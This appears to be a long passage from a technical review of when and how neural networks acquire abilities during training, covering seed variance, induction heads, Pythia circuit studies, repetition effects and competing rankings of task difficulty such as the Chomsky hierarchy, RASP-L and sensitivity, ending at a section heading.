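*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested because of the argument about metrics. The evidence supports that argument for long answers scored by exact match, where we should expect jumps even if accuracy on every token improves smoothly. It doesn't support extending the argument to all jumps, because on some tasks the loss on the one token that matters drops suddenly.

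### Many sudden drops in one smooth curve

The same run can also produce both smooth and sudden curves. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that networks learn many separate skills, called quanta, each of which is either learned or not. They suggested that some skills are useful far more often than others, and that networks learn the most useful ones first. The average loss would then combine many sudden improvements, most of them tiny, so it could fall smoothly.

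They demonstrated this with 500 sparse parity tasks in one dataset. Each input begins with 500 control bits, of which exactly one is on, followed by 100 random bits. The control bit that is on determines which hidden set of three bits the network has to use. The tasks are not equally common. The share of examples belonging to task i is proportional to

i^−(α + 1), with α = 0.4

so the second task is 38 per cent as common as the first.

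For example, suppose a network trains on five tasks, and the time it takes to learn each task is inversely proportional to how common the task is. Suppose also that it learns the most common task at step 1,000, and that the loss on each task falls instantly from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.

| Task | Share of examples | Step at which the network learns it | Average loss afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
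| 1 | 54% | 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 21% | 2,640 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 12% | 4,660 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 8% | 6,960 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 6% | 9,520 | 0 |

The average loss falls in steps that get smaller and further apart. With 500 tasks, the first makes up about 35 per cent of the examples and the hundredth about 0.05 per cent, so learning the hundredth lowers the average loss by only about 0.0004. In Michaud and colleagues' experiment, the loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, at different times for different tasks, but the average fell smoothly and hid these drops.

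The experiment is good evidence that a smooth average can hide sudden learning. The theory behind it, the quantization model, also predicts how fast the average loss should fall as steps and parameters increase, but *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the measured rates on this task did not precisely match those predictions under any of the optimizer settings it tried. With the best settings, the rates tended to lie between the predictions of the quantization model and those of a rival, the Domino model.

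It is also uncertain whether ordinary text divides into skills in this way. Michaud and colleagues examined individual tokens in the Pythia language models and found that the loss on some dropped at one model size, but the loss on most fell at several. They suggest that predicting most tokens requires several skills. This makes the theory hard to refute, because any gradual curve could reflect many skills, and they concede that a smooth underlying process may be a simpler explanation. They also note that they had only one run of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

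### Two groups of runs

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues examined this kind of variation between runs. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The transformers wrote the answer starting from the last digit and had hints marking each digit's position. For each model size, they trained 200 transformers that differed only in their random seeds.

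At many network sizes, the runs split into successes and failures. As the networks grew, the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success, but the share of networks with more than 20 per cent accuracy rose more gradually, as did the average accuracy of those networks.

An invented example shows how this can produce a jump. Suppose successful networks score 90 per cent and the others 0, and the chance of success at three increasing model sizes is 20, 50 and 80 per cent. Average accuracy over many seeds then rises evenly, from 18 to 45 to 72 per cent. A researcher who trains one network of each size has a 64 per cent chance of seeing a single jump from 0 to 90 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance of seeing a larger network do worse than a smaller one.

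Neither side of the original dispute fully anticipated this. If success is partly random, the size at which one series of models jumps isn't necessarily the size needed for the ability. But the two groups also remained under continuous metrics, so the division doesn't come from exact match alone. For one such metric, Zhao and colleagues took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the test questions. They used the highest loss because mistakes are rare in long answers and averaging over all the tokens would hide them.

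One change with scale was abrupt even across all seeds. Highly successful networks appeared as soon as the models had two attention heads per layer or, in the series that varied depth, three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only in considerably larger models, so an experimenter who trained one seed per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

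They also trained 250 seeds per size to count from one number to another, using sequences of up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in testing. As the networks became wider, average accuracy first fell and then rose. The dip came from a temporary fall in the share of networks that succeeded. The successful networks got steadily better throughout this range of widths, which the average alone would not have shown.

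To test whether the pattern extends beyond arithmetic, Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of Qwen2.5, a language model with 500 million parameters, and gave each copy new random weights in its last attention layer and output layer. They then continued training each copy on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they did not produce answers in the required format. At 10 per cent, the copies split into one group near zero and another at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all copies scored around chance or better. The loss on the MMLU questions also split into two groups at 10 per cent, but the ordinary training loss did not. Most of the jump here comes from learning the answer format, so it is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

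These experiments compare finished networks, so they are direct evidence about emergence with scale but only indirect evidence about emergence in training. The two may be connected, because the addition runs stopped at 30,000 steps and some of the failures might have succeeded later. If so, the groups would differ partly in when they acquire the ability. The step at which an ability is acquired also varies at random between seeds of the Pythia models.

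### What an experiment has to report

To separate these explanations, an experimenter needs to record both exact accuracy and a continuous measure at every checkpoint. The continuous measure should be the loss on each answer token separately, or at least on the token that decides the answer, because easy tokens can dominate an average. If the loss on every token falls steadily while exact accuracy jumps, compounding across tokens is the likely cause. If the loss on a decisive token also stays flat and then drops, changing the metric won't remove the jump.

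Researchers need both measures for each task and difficulty level. In Michaud and colleagues' dataset, the network learns each of the 500 tasks suddenly, but the average over all of them looks smooth.

Researchers also need to plot each seed separately. If ten runs jump from 0 to 100 per cent accuracy at steps 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000, their average rises by 10 points every thousand steps and reaches 50 per cent at step 5,000, although no run is ever 50 per cent accurate. For the same reason, an internal signal that changes at step 3,000 in the averaged data may come before the jump in some runs and after it in others. Researchers have to compare the signal and the ability within each run before they can call the signal a warning.

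## The case for studying natural pre-training directly

Small tasks may be the wrong thing to measure, however good the measurements are. Language models learn from text that mixes many skills, some far more common than others, and repeats names, phrases and facts. Sums appear in receipts, textbooks and football scores, and what a model learns about dates or counting may help with them. Billa's testbed, by contrast, gives all 24 combinations of task and level an equal share of the data. If frequency, repetition and the presence of other tasks largely determine when an ability appears, an acquisition step mostly reflects the experimenter's choices. In that case, researchers who want to know when language models acquire abilities should study language models directly, as several groups have done.

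### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" before, the head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which records at each position what the previous token was. The induction head attends to a position where that record matches the current token and copies the token there.

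Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed these heads through the training of 34 transformers. They identified the heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model can predict only by copying. They also measured in-context learning in a broad sense, as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage.

In models with more than one layer, the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed constant. A drop of 0.4 means the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, in which no head can build on an earlier one, did not form induction heads or show this improvement.

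Two experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning. In one, Olsson and colleagues let each head combine information about a token with information about the one before it, so that a single layer could form induction heads, which normally takes two. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In the other, disabling the induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not disable heads in the large models and had only 15 checkpoints for them, so the coincidence in timing there is weaker evidence. They point out that a third change, such as the model learning to combine its layers, could have produced both the induction heads and the improvement.

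The models also got worse at some predictions. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley" and then by "Potter", and the loss on "Potter" rose as the heads formed. This decline can't show up in a task where copying is always right.

### Grammar in BERT

BERT is an older language model that learns by filling in hidden words. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained it on Wikipedia and books with three random seeds. They measured how well its attention connected grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun, by comparing the connections with annotated newspaper articles. They also tested its grammatical ability by checking whether it gave the acceptable sentence in a pair of similar sentences a higher score.

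With every seed, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention score jumped at the start of this drop, and grammatical accuracy began its own rise later in the same drop. Both jumps remained under continuous metrics. To date a jump in a measure f, Chen and colleagues take the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. If accuracy is 52, 53 and 70 per cent at three points Δ apart, the gain grows from 1 point to 17, and the value at the middle point is 16. The formula finds the sharpest upward bend. It returns a step even for a curve with no real jump, so one still has to look at the curve.

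To find out whether the attention pattern matters for learning, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ discourages the pattern and a negative λ encourages it. Discouraging it throughout training prevented the rise in grammatical ability. This is better evidence than the order of the two jumps. However, the penalty discourages attention between related words for any purpose, so it may have blocked more than grammar.

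Encouraging the pattern helped early in training but produced a worse model later. Discouraging it for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model at step 100,000, though the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues infer that the pattern competes with another useful strategy, which appears around step 6,000 in models trained with the pattern suppressed. If abilities compete this way, when one appears depends on what else the model is learning, and a single-task testbed leaves out most of that competition.

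### Circuits in Pythia

The Pythia models (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) are the main public resource for this kind of research. There are 16 of them, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In one set, models of every size trained on the same English text in the same order. A second set trained on a copy of that text with near-duplicates removed.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used the checkpoints to follow four simple abilities. One is completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another is giving a war that began in 1732 a later end date. The other two concern pronouns and verb agreement. They also searched models of up to 2.8 billion parameters for each ability's circuit, the smallest set of connected components that recovers at least 80 per cent of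 the model's performance.

Above a certain size, bigger models did not learn these abilities sooner. On the names task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned about as slowly as the one with 160 million. Heads that copy the correct name appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens into training in models of different sizes. Tigges and colleagues suggest that the shared data could explain this, since every model encounters a given skill equally often. However, they did not vary the data, and the models also share a batch size and a training procedure, which could also explain the result.

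They also found that an ability can outlast the components that first produced it. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance stayed steady. The model kept using the same general method, and the main name-handling heads accounted for more than 70 per cent of the measured effect at later checkpoints. Earlier studies that trained for at most 50 million tokens had not seen heads replaced in this way. A warning signal tied to one head could therefore disappear while the ability remains.

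Biderman and colleagues compared the Pythia models' accuracy on tasks with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, the two became correlated only after step 65,000, or 45 per cent of the way through training. Smaller models showed hardly any correlation. An experiment with small models or short runs could easily miss an effect like this.

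### Breakthroughs inside a smooth loss curve

The studies so far tested for abilities that researchers had chosen in advance. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed POLCA, which searches for sudden learning without requiring anyone to name a skill first. It builds on Michaud and colleagues' suggestion that predicting a single token often requires several skills, so it splits the loss by the direction in which the weights move as well as by token.

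The researchers first choose the directions. At regular intervals in training, they find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, excluding directions they have already chosen. They then estimate how much the movement along each direction changed the loss on each token. To a first approximation,

change in loss ≈ (slope of the token's loss along the direction) × (distance the weights moved along it)

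Suppose the weights move 0.2 along each of two directions, and the slopes for one token are −0.5 and 0.3. The changes are −0.10 and +0.06, so the token's ordinary loss falls by only 0.04, which hides most of the improvement along the first direction. The full method also corrects for curvature. Adding up the changes over training gives each token a separate curve for each direction. The researchers then group tokens whose curves have similar shapes, assuming that tokens that improve together along one direction depend on the same skill.

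They tested POLCA on three-digit addition, using a transformer with 9 million parameters and measuring the loss every 20 steps. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated them by digit position but did not isolate carrying. In the group with the largest share of carries, only 51 per cent of the tokens involved one. With POLCA, the highest share was 97 per cent. Comparing the best groups favours POLCA, because POLCA groups the tokens again for each direction and so has more chances of a good result. But one of the top two directions already gave a group with 90 per cent carries, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

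About 36 per cent of POLCA's groups had their sharpest bend after step 1,000, by which point the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. These bends come from the same kind of formula Chen and colleagues used, so some may be slight.

Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens that fitted a simple grammatical description. One group contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and its loss dropped suddenly along one direction while the ordinary loss fell smoothly. This evidence is weaker than that from addition, because nobody has a complete list of the skills in Wikipedia to compare the groups with, and because the researchers refined the labels by hand. They needed an exact task to show that the method worked before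 they applied it to text.

### Easy tasks that help with hard ones

Some of the best evidence against single-task testbeds comes from small tasks. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on nested expressions, such as max(2, 3, 4 + 5), with arithmetic modulo a fixed number. It estimated the smallest model that could learn each operation, defined as the size at which accuracy reaches 80 per cent of its eventual level, and then repeated this with other operations in the training data.

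| Operation tested | Trained together with | Modulus | Size needed alone ÷ size needed together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | Product | not prime | 3.6 ± 1.6 |
| Product | Maximum | prime or not | 3.3 ± 1.3 |
| Sum | Product | prime | 0.85 ± 0.25 |
| Product | Sum and maximum | prime | 0.77 ± 0.13 |

A ratio above 1 means that the mixture lets a smaller model succeed. Products help with sums when the modulus isn't prime, probably because they lead the network to group numbers in a useful way. Modulo 20, a product is even whenever one of the factors is even, so separating even numbers from odd ones helps with products as well as sums. This rule doesn't hold modulo 23, because subtracting 23 turns an even number into an odd one. Pairing sums with alternating addition and subtraction, which looks like a closely related task, did not help either.

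These ratios concern model size, but Both and colleagues also compared training times. Modulo 26, a model trained on maxima, medians and sums together learned in half the steps of a model trained on sums alone, although sums were only part of its data. This comparison rests on three runs. The model trained on all three tasks learned maxima first, then medians and then sums, and its representation of the numbers became orderly before its accuracy on sums rose.

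Other experiments support this explanation. When the researchers replaced the addition table with a shuffled one, in which the order of the numbers is useless, also training on maxima and medians made the task harder. The paper gives the mixed model's accuracy on the shuffled table as 60 per cent in one place and about 20 per cent in another, but both are poor. A model that began with products and sums and gradually moved to sums alone reached over 95 per cent accuracy, while a model trained only on sums stayed at about 15 per cent. An experimenter who had run only the second model would have concluded that it couldn't learn modular addition.

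### Repetition

Repetition also changes when abilities emerge. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which the network has to attend to only a few tokens. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* links sudden jumps in Pythia to attention patterns of this kind.

In their simplest task, the input is a series of T tokens, each a list of d random numbers, and the answer depends only on the last token. Attention starts out evenly spread, so the important token has only 1/T of the weight and the network learns little from it. As the network gets better at transforming that token, it gains more from attending to it, and more attention in turn speeds up the transformation. This feedback produces a long plateau followed by a sharp drop. The length of the plateau is approximately proportional to

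T × √d / B

where B is the number of times the important token appears. Doubling the length of the input doubles the plateau, and showing the token four times cuts it to a quarter. In a standard two-layer transformer the effects had the same direction but different sizes. The plateau grew as T to the power 0.80 and d to the power 1.29, so the simple formula doesn't predict exact times there.

Repetition across examples works differently. In the simple task, Zucchet and colleagues made one token appear in the important position with probability p. By their analysis, this divides the length of the plateau by √(p²d + (1 − p)²), where d is how many numbers represent each token. With d = 64 and p = 0.25, the plateau is less than half as long. The network learns the common token quickly, which draws its attention to the right position and helps it learn the others.

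They found similar effects in associative recall, where the network reads a list of paired symbols and then has to give the partner of one symbol. Transformers typically solve this with an induction head. The time until accuracy reached 5 per cent grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so twice as many pairs took 4.8 times as long. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived a similar result for a minimal version of the task in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, with the time growing as the square of the input length.

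Repeating the queried symbol within a list made recall emerge up to four times as fast, and making two symbols more common across lists made it emerge up to twice as fast. Zucchet and colleagues tested the networks on lists without repetition, so familiarity with the repeated symbols does not fully explain these gains. Too much repetition hurt, because a network can then often succeed by choosing the most frequent partner in the list, a strategy that fails on ordinary lists.

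The step at which a model learns a task when trained on it alone, with evenly drawn examples, may therefore differ by a factor of two or more from the step at which it learns the same task in another mixture. It can learn the task later as well as earlier, since some mixtures slow learning down.

### What natural pre-training costs

Unlike modular addition, natural text has no known algorithm to compare a model with. Tigges and colleagues had to infer the model's method from the trained model itself, and a circuit that recovers 80 per cent of performance may leave out a second mechanism. They acknowledge that there is no definitive way to check that a circuit is complete.

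It is also hard to know what data a model has already been trained on. Developers of most large models don't publish their training data. Pythia is an exception, since Biderman and colleagues provide a tool that reproduces the contents of every batch. A researcher can use it to count how often "17 + 25 = 42" occurs before a given step, but it is much harder to count every invoice, table or word problem that contains the same sum, so memorization is hard to rule out.

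Repeating a pre-training run with different random seeds takes a lot of compute. The original Pythia has one run for each model size and version of the data. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found training largely stable, with some exceptions. At 300 billion tokens per run, the new runs required about 13.5 trillion tokens of training, and the largest of these models has only 410 million parameters. Many studies still rely on one or two runs. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which follows how attention heads come to resolve ambiguous words, bases its main analysis on two Pythia models and adds nine seeds of the smaller one as a check.

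Checkpoint spacing is the main limit on how precisely researchers can time when abilities emerge. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at step 1,000 and every 1,000 steps after that. Researchers can't put two abilities in order if both appear within the same interval, and at step 2,000 the interval is half of all the training so far. Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, a period that contains only one Pythia checkpoint, at step 2,000. The range in which name-copying heads appeared contains three. Tigges and colleagues report that these heads emerged during or just before the ability they support, and the checkpoint spacing allows little more precision than that.

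POLCA needs far more frequent loss measurements than Pythia's later checkpoints would allow. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the loss 50 times as often, and they expect measuring at that rate to be impractical for larger models.

### Varying the mixture in a testbed

Users of testbeds can reply that mixture and frequency are settings they can vary too. The experiments on joint training and repetition used testbeds, and Michaud and colleagues deliberately gave their 500 parity tasks unequal frequencies. Researchers could hardly have learned from Pythia that training on products helps with sums only when the modulus isn't prime. To find that, they had to change one ingredient, keep the rest fixed and train many models.

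Similar experiments are possible with natural text, but each one takes a lot of compute. Biderman and colleagues retrained Pythia models for the last 7 or 21 per cent of the run on text with most pronouns made feminine, and this reduced gender bias on a targeted test. Even the shorter version requires training each model on about 21 billion tokens.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that testbeds must leave out the conditions that matter, but it is less helpful for deciding which tasks to mix. Eight tasks can be combined in 255 ways, even before choosing how common each should be. The failed pairing of sums with alternating sums suggests that obvious similarity is a poor guide to which tasks help each other. Experimenters can also vary only the conditions they have thought of, while ordinary text contains the others too.

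A testbed is therefore more convincing when its results hold across several mixtures. In Billa's testbed, for example, one could cut addition to a tenth of its current share and retrain. If addition still emerged after sorting and before two-digit multiplication, the order would probably reflect the tasks themselves. If the order changed, the original acquisition steps would mainly be a result of the equal shares that Billa chose.

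## Does the designer's order of difficulty match the model's?

An independent ranking of difficulty would help show whether models learn tasks in a certain order because of the tasks themselves or because of the experimenter's choices. Experimenters usually rank tasks by input length, assuming that more digits or bits make a task harder. Billa's networks don't learn comparison or parity in that order, although this may be because the passing score is close to chance.

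Other rankings start from the structure of the task. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues rank tasks by the simplest kind of machine that can perform them (*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, 2022). Zhou, Bradley and colleagues propose looking for a short program for the task in a language modelled on the transformer (*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, 2023). Hahn and Rofin count how many single-bit changes to an input would change the answer (*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, 2024).

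| Ranking | Copying | Sorting | Parity | Modular arithmetic | What it concerns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input length | harder when longer | harder when longer | harder when longer | harder when longer | learning, by assumption |
| Class of machine | hard | hard | easy | easy without brackets | what a machine can compute at any length |
| Program length | easy if no symbol repeats, otherwise hard | easy | hard | not ranked | mainly extension to longer inputs |
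| Sensitivity | easy | intermediate | hard | hard | how fragile a learned solution is |

Hahn and Rofin's theory covers only tasks with a single answer computed from bits. The table extends their count to copying, sorting and modular arithmetic by applying it to each output separately. For example, changing one number in a sum modulo 5 always changes the answer, just as flipping one bit always changes the parity.

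### The simplest machine that can do the task

The Chomsky hierarchy sorts problems by the kind of memory they require. Finite-state machines, at the bottom, have a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Parity needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and a running total modulo 5 needs five. Reversing a string requires a stack, from which the machine can take only the most recent item. Copying requires a tape that the machine can read at any point, because the first symbol in has to come out first. Sorting belongs to the same class as copying.

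Delétang and colleagues trained networks on new strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The table gives the percentage of correct output symbols for the best of ten seeds. In the copying task, the network had to write the string twice.

| Task | Machine required | Guessing | Recurrent network | LSTM | Transformer | Recurrent network with tape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
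| Parity | finite-state | 50 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 |
| Modular arithmetic, no brackets | finite-state | 20 | 100 | 100 | 24.2 | 100 |
| Reversing | stack | 50 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 |
| Copying | tape | 50 | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Sorting | tape | 20 | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 70.7 |

The ranking matches the results for the plain recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state. It solved the two tasks that need only a fixed number of states and failed on the other three. The transformer showed almost the opposite pattern: it succeeded on sorting and failed on parity. Delétang and colleagues suggest that longer strings give the transformer position labels unlike any in its training data. This matters less for sorting, because the answer depends on how often each value occurs, not on its position.

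A network can learn a task at the trained lengths and still fail at longer ones. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2027) report that a transformer reversed strings of 40 symbols without error but was at chance by length 50. The parity score is harder to interpret, because transformers in several studies cited by Zhou and colleagues could not fit even the training data once the strings passed a certain length.

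The hierarchy also poorly predicts which tasks networks learn first at fixed lengths. All six of Billa's models learned every level of copying before any level of modular arithmetic, although copying requires a more powerful machine.

### Short programs for transformers

A transformer applies a fixed number of layers, so within one pass it can't repeat a step as many times as a long input may require. RASP is a programming language with the same restriction, so it has no loops. Its main operation imitates attention by selecting earlier tokens that satisfy a condition. Zhou and colleagues created a narrower version, RASP-L, to exclude programs that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn. Programs in RASP-L can compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but they can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

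"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer will probably extend a task to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves it at every length and the training data rule out shorter programs that work only on the training lengths. Sorting takes one line of RASP-L. Copying is easy when no symbol repeats, because an induction head can do it. Copying a string made of only two symbols is harder, because each occurs many times and the network has to track its exact position. For parity, the natural method updates a running answer bit by bit, which needs a loop.

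The experiments fit this division. Transformers trained to copy sequences of up to 40 different symbols copied sequences of 50 perfectly. On parity and ordinary addition, transformers did no better than chance when test inputs were at least five tokens longer than the training inputs.

Zhou and colleagues then rewrote the hard tasks so that short programs could solve them. For parity, the network had to write down the running answer at each 1 in the string, with extra symbols marking the positions. After training on strings of length up to 40, every run solved strings of length 50. For finding the most common symbol, they added intermediate steps that looked helpful but required a longer program, and the transformer learned more slowly and generalized worse. These changes are better evidence than the original division into easy and hard tasks because they tested both whether a shorter program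 makes a task easier and whether a longer one makes it harder.

In the few cases compared, networks also trained faster on tasks with shorter RASP-L programs. With position markers, they learned addition faster when they wrote the answer from the last digit to the first, which allows a shorter program. RASP-L is therefore relevant to when in training a task is learned, although it is mainly a theory of how networks generalize to longer inputs. Its "hard" label can be misleading when input length is fixed. RASP-L rates copying as hard when tokens repeat, as they often do in Billa's random digit strings, yet copying is among the first tasks Billa's networks learn.

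*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports results for transformers that researchers can convert into readable programs, trained in 48 configurations with five seeds each. The best models got every sorting problem and 99.8 per cent of reversals entirely right, but only 2.7 per cent of sums. This agrees with RASP-L about sorting and addition, though results from the best runs don't show how reliably training succeeds.

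A practical weakness is that nobody has a general way to find the shortest program. A task counts as hard if Zhou and colleagues could not write a simple solution, but a better programmer might find one. Whether a task counts as hard also depends heavily on the restrictions added to RASP, since Hahn and Rofin show that parity has a simple program in the original version. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that RASP describes what a transformer can compute more than what it will learn. According to the paper, a large transformer with random starting weights will probably mix many computations together, so the transformer may not easily find a solution just because the program is short.

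### Sensitivity to single bits

The average sensitivity of a task f on strings of n bits is

as(f) = (1 / 2ⁿ) × Σ over all strings x of the number of bits whose flip changes f(x)

With three bits, flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity has an average sensitivity of 3. For majority (whether most of the bits are ones), no single flip changes the answer for 000 or 111, but two of the three possible flips do for each of the other six strings, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5. With 31 bits, the averages are 31 for parity and about 4.5 for majority. The sensitivity of parity over a hidden subset equals the size of the subset, however long the string is.

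A transformer can express parity, since researchers have built one by hand that does. Hahn and Rofin prove that such solutions are fragile. They measure the average squared change in a network's output after a small random change to its weights. For a network that answers +1 or −1, as the strings become very long, this change is at least

as(f) / n − a term that shrinks rapidly as the network gets wider

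For parity of all n bits, as(f)/n is 1. The average squared change would also be 1 if the altered network always output 0, which gives no information about the answer. For parity of only three of the bits, as(f)/n is 3/n, which approaches zero as n grows. Finding a good solution for full parity therefore means finding a very small region in the space of possible weights.

In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, Hahn and Rofin found that this fragility rose steadily with length for parity. It was far lower for majority and two other low-sensitivity tasks, and hardly increased with length. In 39 runs on 25-bit parity, fragility jumped when the loss fell to zero. They discarded runs that did not learn the task, so the results describe the learned solutions, not how often training finds them.

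The theory also explains why writing down intermediate answers helps. Each step then depends only on the previous answer and one new bit, so its sensitivity is at most 2. With intermediate answers written down, fragility stayed low even at lengths around 300.

Hahn and Rofin state that their proofs concern very long inputs and the shape of the loss around a solution, not the course of training. The proofs also apply to encoders, in which every position can attend to the whole input, whereas most of the testbeds here use models that attend only to earlier tokens. Sensitivity is a good reason to expect models to have trouble with long parities, but it doesn't predict the training step at which a model will learn a short one.

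### Parities of s out of S bits

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* tests difficulty more directly by varying s, the number of input bits that determine each output bit. The input is a string of S random bits, and the output is another S bits, each the parity of its own hidden subset of s input bits. The subsets stay fixed throughout a training run. The model is a one-layer transformer with eight attention heads.

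With eight bits, the model learned the task for every subset size. With 16, it learned very small and very large subsets but struggled when about half the bits mattered. With 32, it almost always failed to learn within 10,000 steps, except when the subset contained one bit or all 32. The researchers averaged the loss over three seeds.

One possible explanation is the number of subsets the network has to choose from. As in ordinary sparse parity, a wrong subset gives little indication of where the right one lies. The number of subsets of size s is

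S! / (s! (S − s)!)

There are (16 × 15 × 14) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 560 ways to choose three of 16 bits. The paper doesn't report such counts, but they follow from the task's definition.

| Bits that matter | Candidate subsets per output | Result within 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 8 | 70 | learned |
| 3 of 16 | 560 | learned |
| 8 of 16 | 12,870 | almost no progress |
| 16 of 16 | 1 | learned |
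| 1 of 32 | 32 | learned |
| 2 of 32 | 496 | usually not learned |
| 3 of 32 | 4,960 | no progress |
| 31 of 32 | 32 | usually not learned |
| 32 of 32 | 1 | learned |

The count fits the results for eight and 16 bits. Like the difficulty, it is largest when half the bits matter and small when few or nearly all of them do. Neither the size of the subset nor its sensitivity would predict this pattern, because both keep rising until all 16 bits matter.

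The designer's order matches the model's less well when the number of bits changes. Three of 32 has 4,960 candidates, well under half the number for eight of 16, yet the transformer made no progress on either. This could still fit the designer's order, because the threshold for learning may lie below 4,960 candidates, and runs that stop at 10,000 steps can't show which of the two tasks is harder. Two of 32 is a stronger counterexample because the model didn't learn it, even though it has fewer candidates than three of 16, which the model could learn. The entries for two and 31 of 32 rest on the paper's general statement about 32 bits, so a few runs may have been exceptions.

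Choosing 1 relevant bit out of 32 and choosing 31 out of 32 both give 32 candidate subsets, but the results differ. When only one bit matters, the output equals that bit, so attending to it slightly more immediately improves the prediction. When 31 bits matter, no single bit is correlated with the answer. The two tasks therefore differ in the feedback the network gets during its search, which the number of subsets doesn't measure.

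The success at 32 of 32 may also have little to do with parity. In that setting all 32 outputs are the same, and the model can see the outputs it has already produced. If it guesses the first and copies it 31 times, its average loss on the output is only 0.69/32, or about 0.02. This shortcut is plausible because Gopalani and Hu found that transformers learn repetition almost without a plateau. The network could also be computing the parity, since attention spread evenly over the input gives the average of the bits, which determines the number of ones. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* gives this as a reason to expect that some transformers can learn parity. The loss on the first output bit alone would show whether the model is guessing that bit or computing it.

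Copying doesn't help as much when each output is the parity of 31 of the 32 input bits. Two neighbouring outputs usually differ by the parity of the two bits they omit, so after the first output, the network still has to find those two bits.

### Supplying the attention pattern

Because the experimenters know which bits are in the hidden subsets, they can direct the network's attention to them by adding a constant to those bits' attention scores before the network converts the scores into weights. With this help, training on subsets of eight out of 16 bits converged in under 1,000 steps, whereas without it the network made almost no progress in 10,000. The network therefore learns to compute the parity easily once it attends to the right bits.

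This shows that the difficulty lies in the search but doesn't explain why some searches take longer. If the hard part is finding the subset, revealing it should help whether the obstacle is the number of candidates or the lack of feedback.

The second task uses cellular automata, rows of coloured cells that all update at once. A rule sets each cell's next colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The researchers used four colours and 256 rules, and the model had to infer from earlier rows which rule was in use. Each prediction depends on three cells in the same relative positions, so a longer row does not make the pattern more complicated.

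The plateau nevertheless grew as the row lengthened from four cells to 256, and at 512 cells a four-layer model made no progress in 10,000 steps. Supplying the correct attention kept the plateau to about 100 steps at every length. Here input length predicts difficulty well, even though the rule for each cell stays the same.

Other changes that seem to make the task harder, such as more rules, more colours or several applications of the rule between rows, could increase the total training required but generally did not lengthen the plateau before the first progress. Adding rows at first shortened the plateau by giving the model more evidence about the rule, but adding still more lengthened it by making the relevant cells harder to find. Which of two tasks is harder can therefore depend on whether the experimenter measures the training needed for the first improvement or for full mastery.

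### The ranking changes with the architecture

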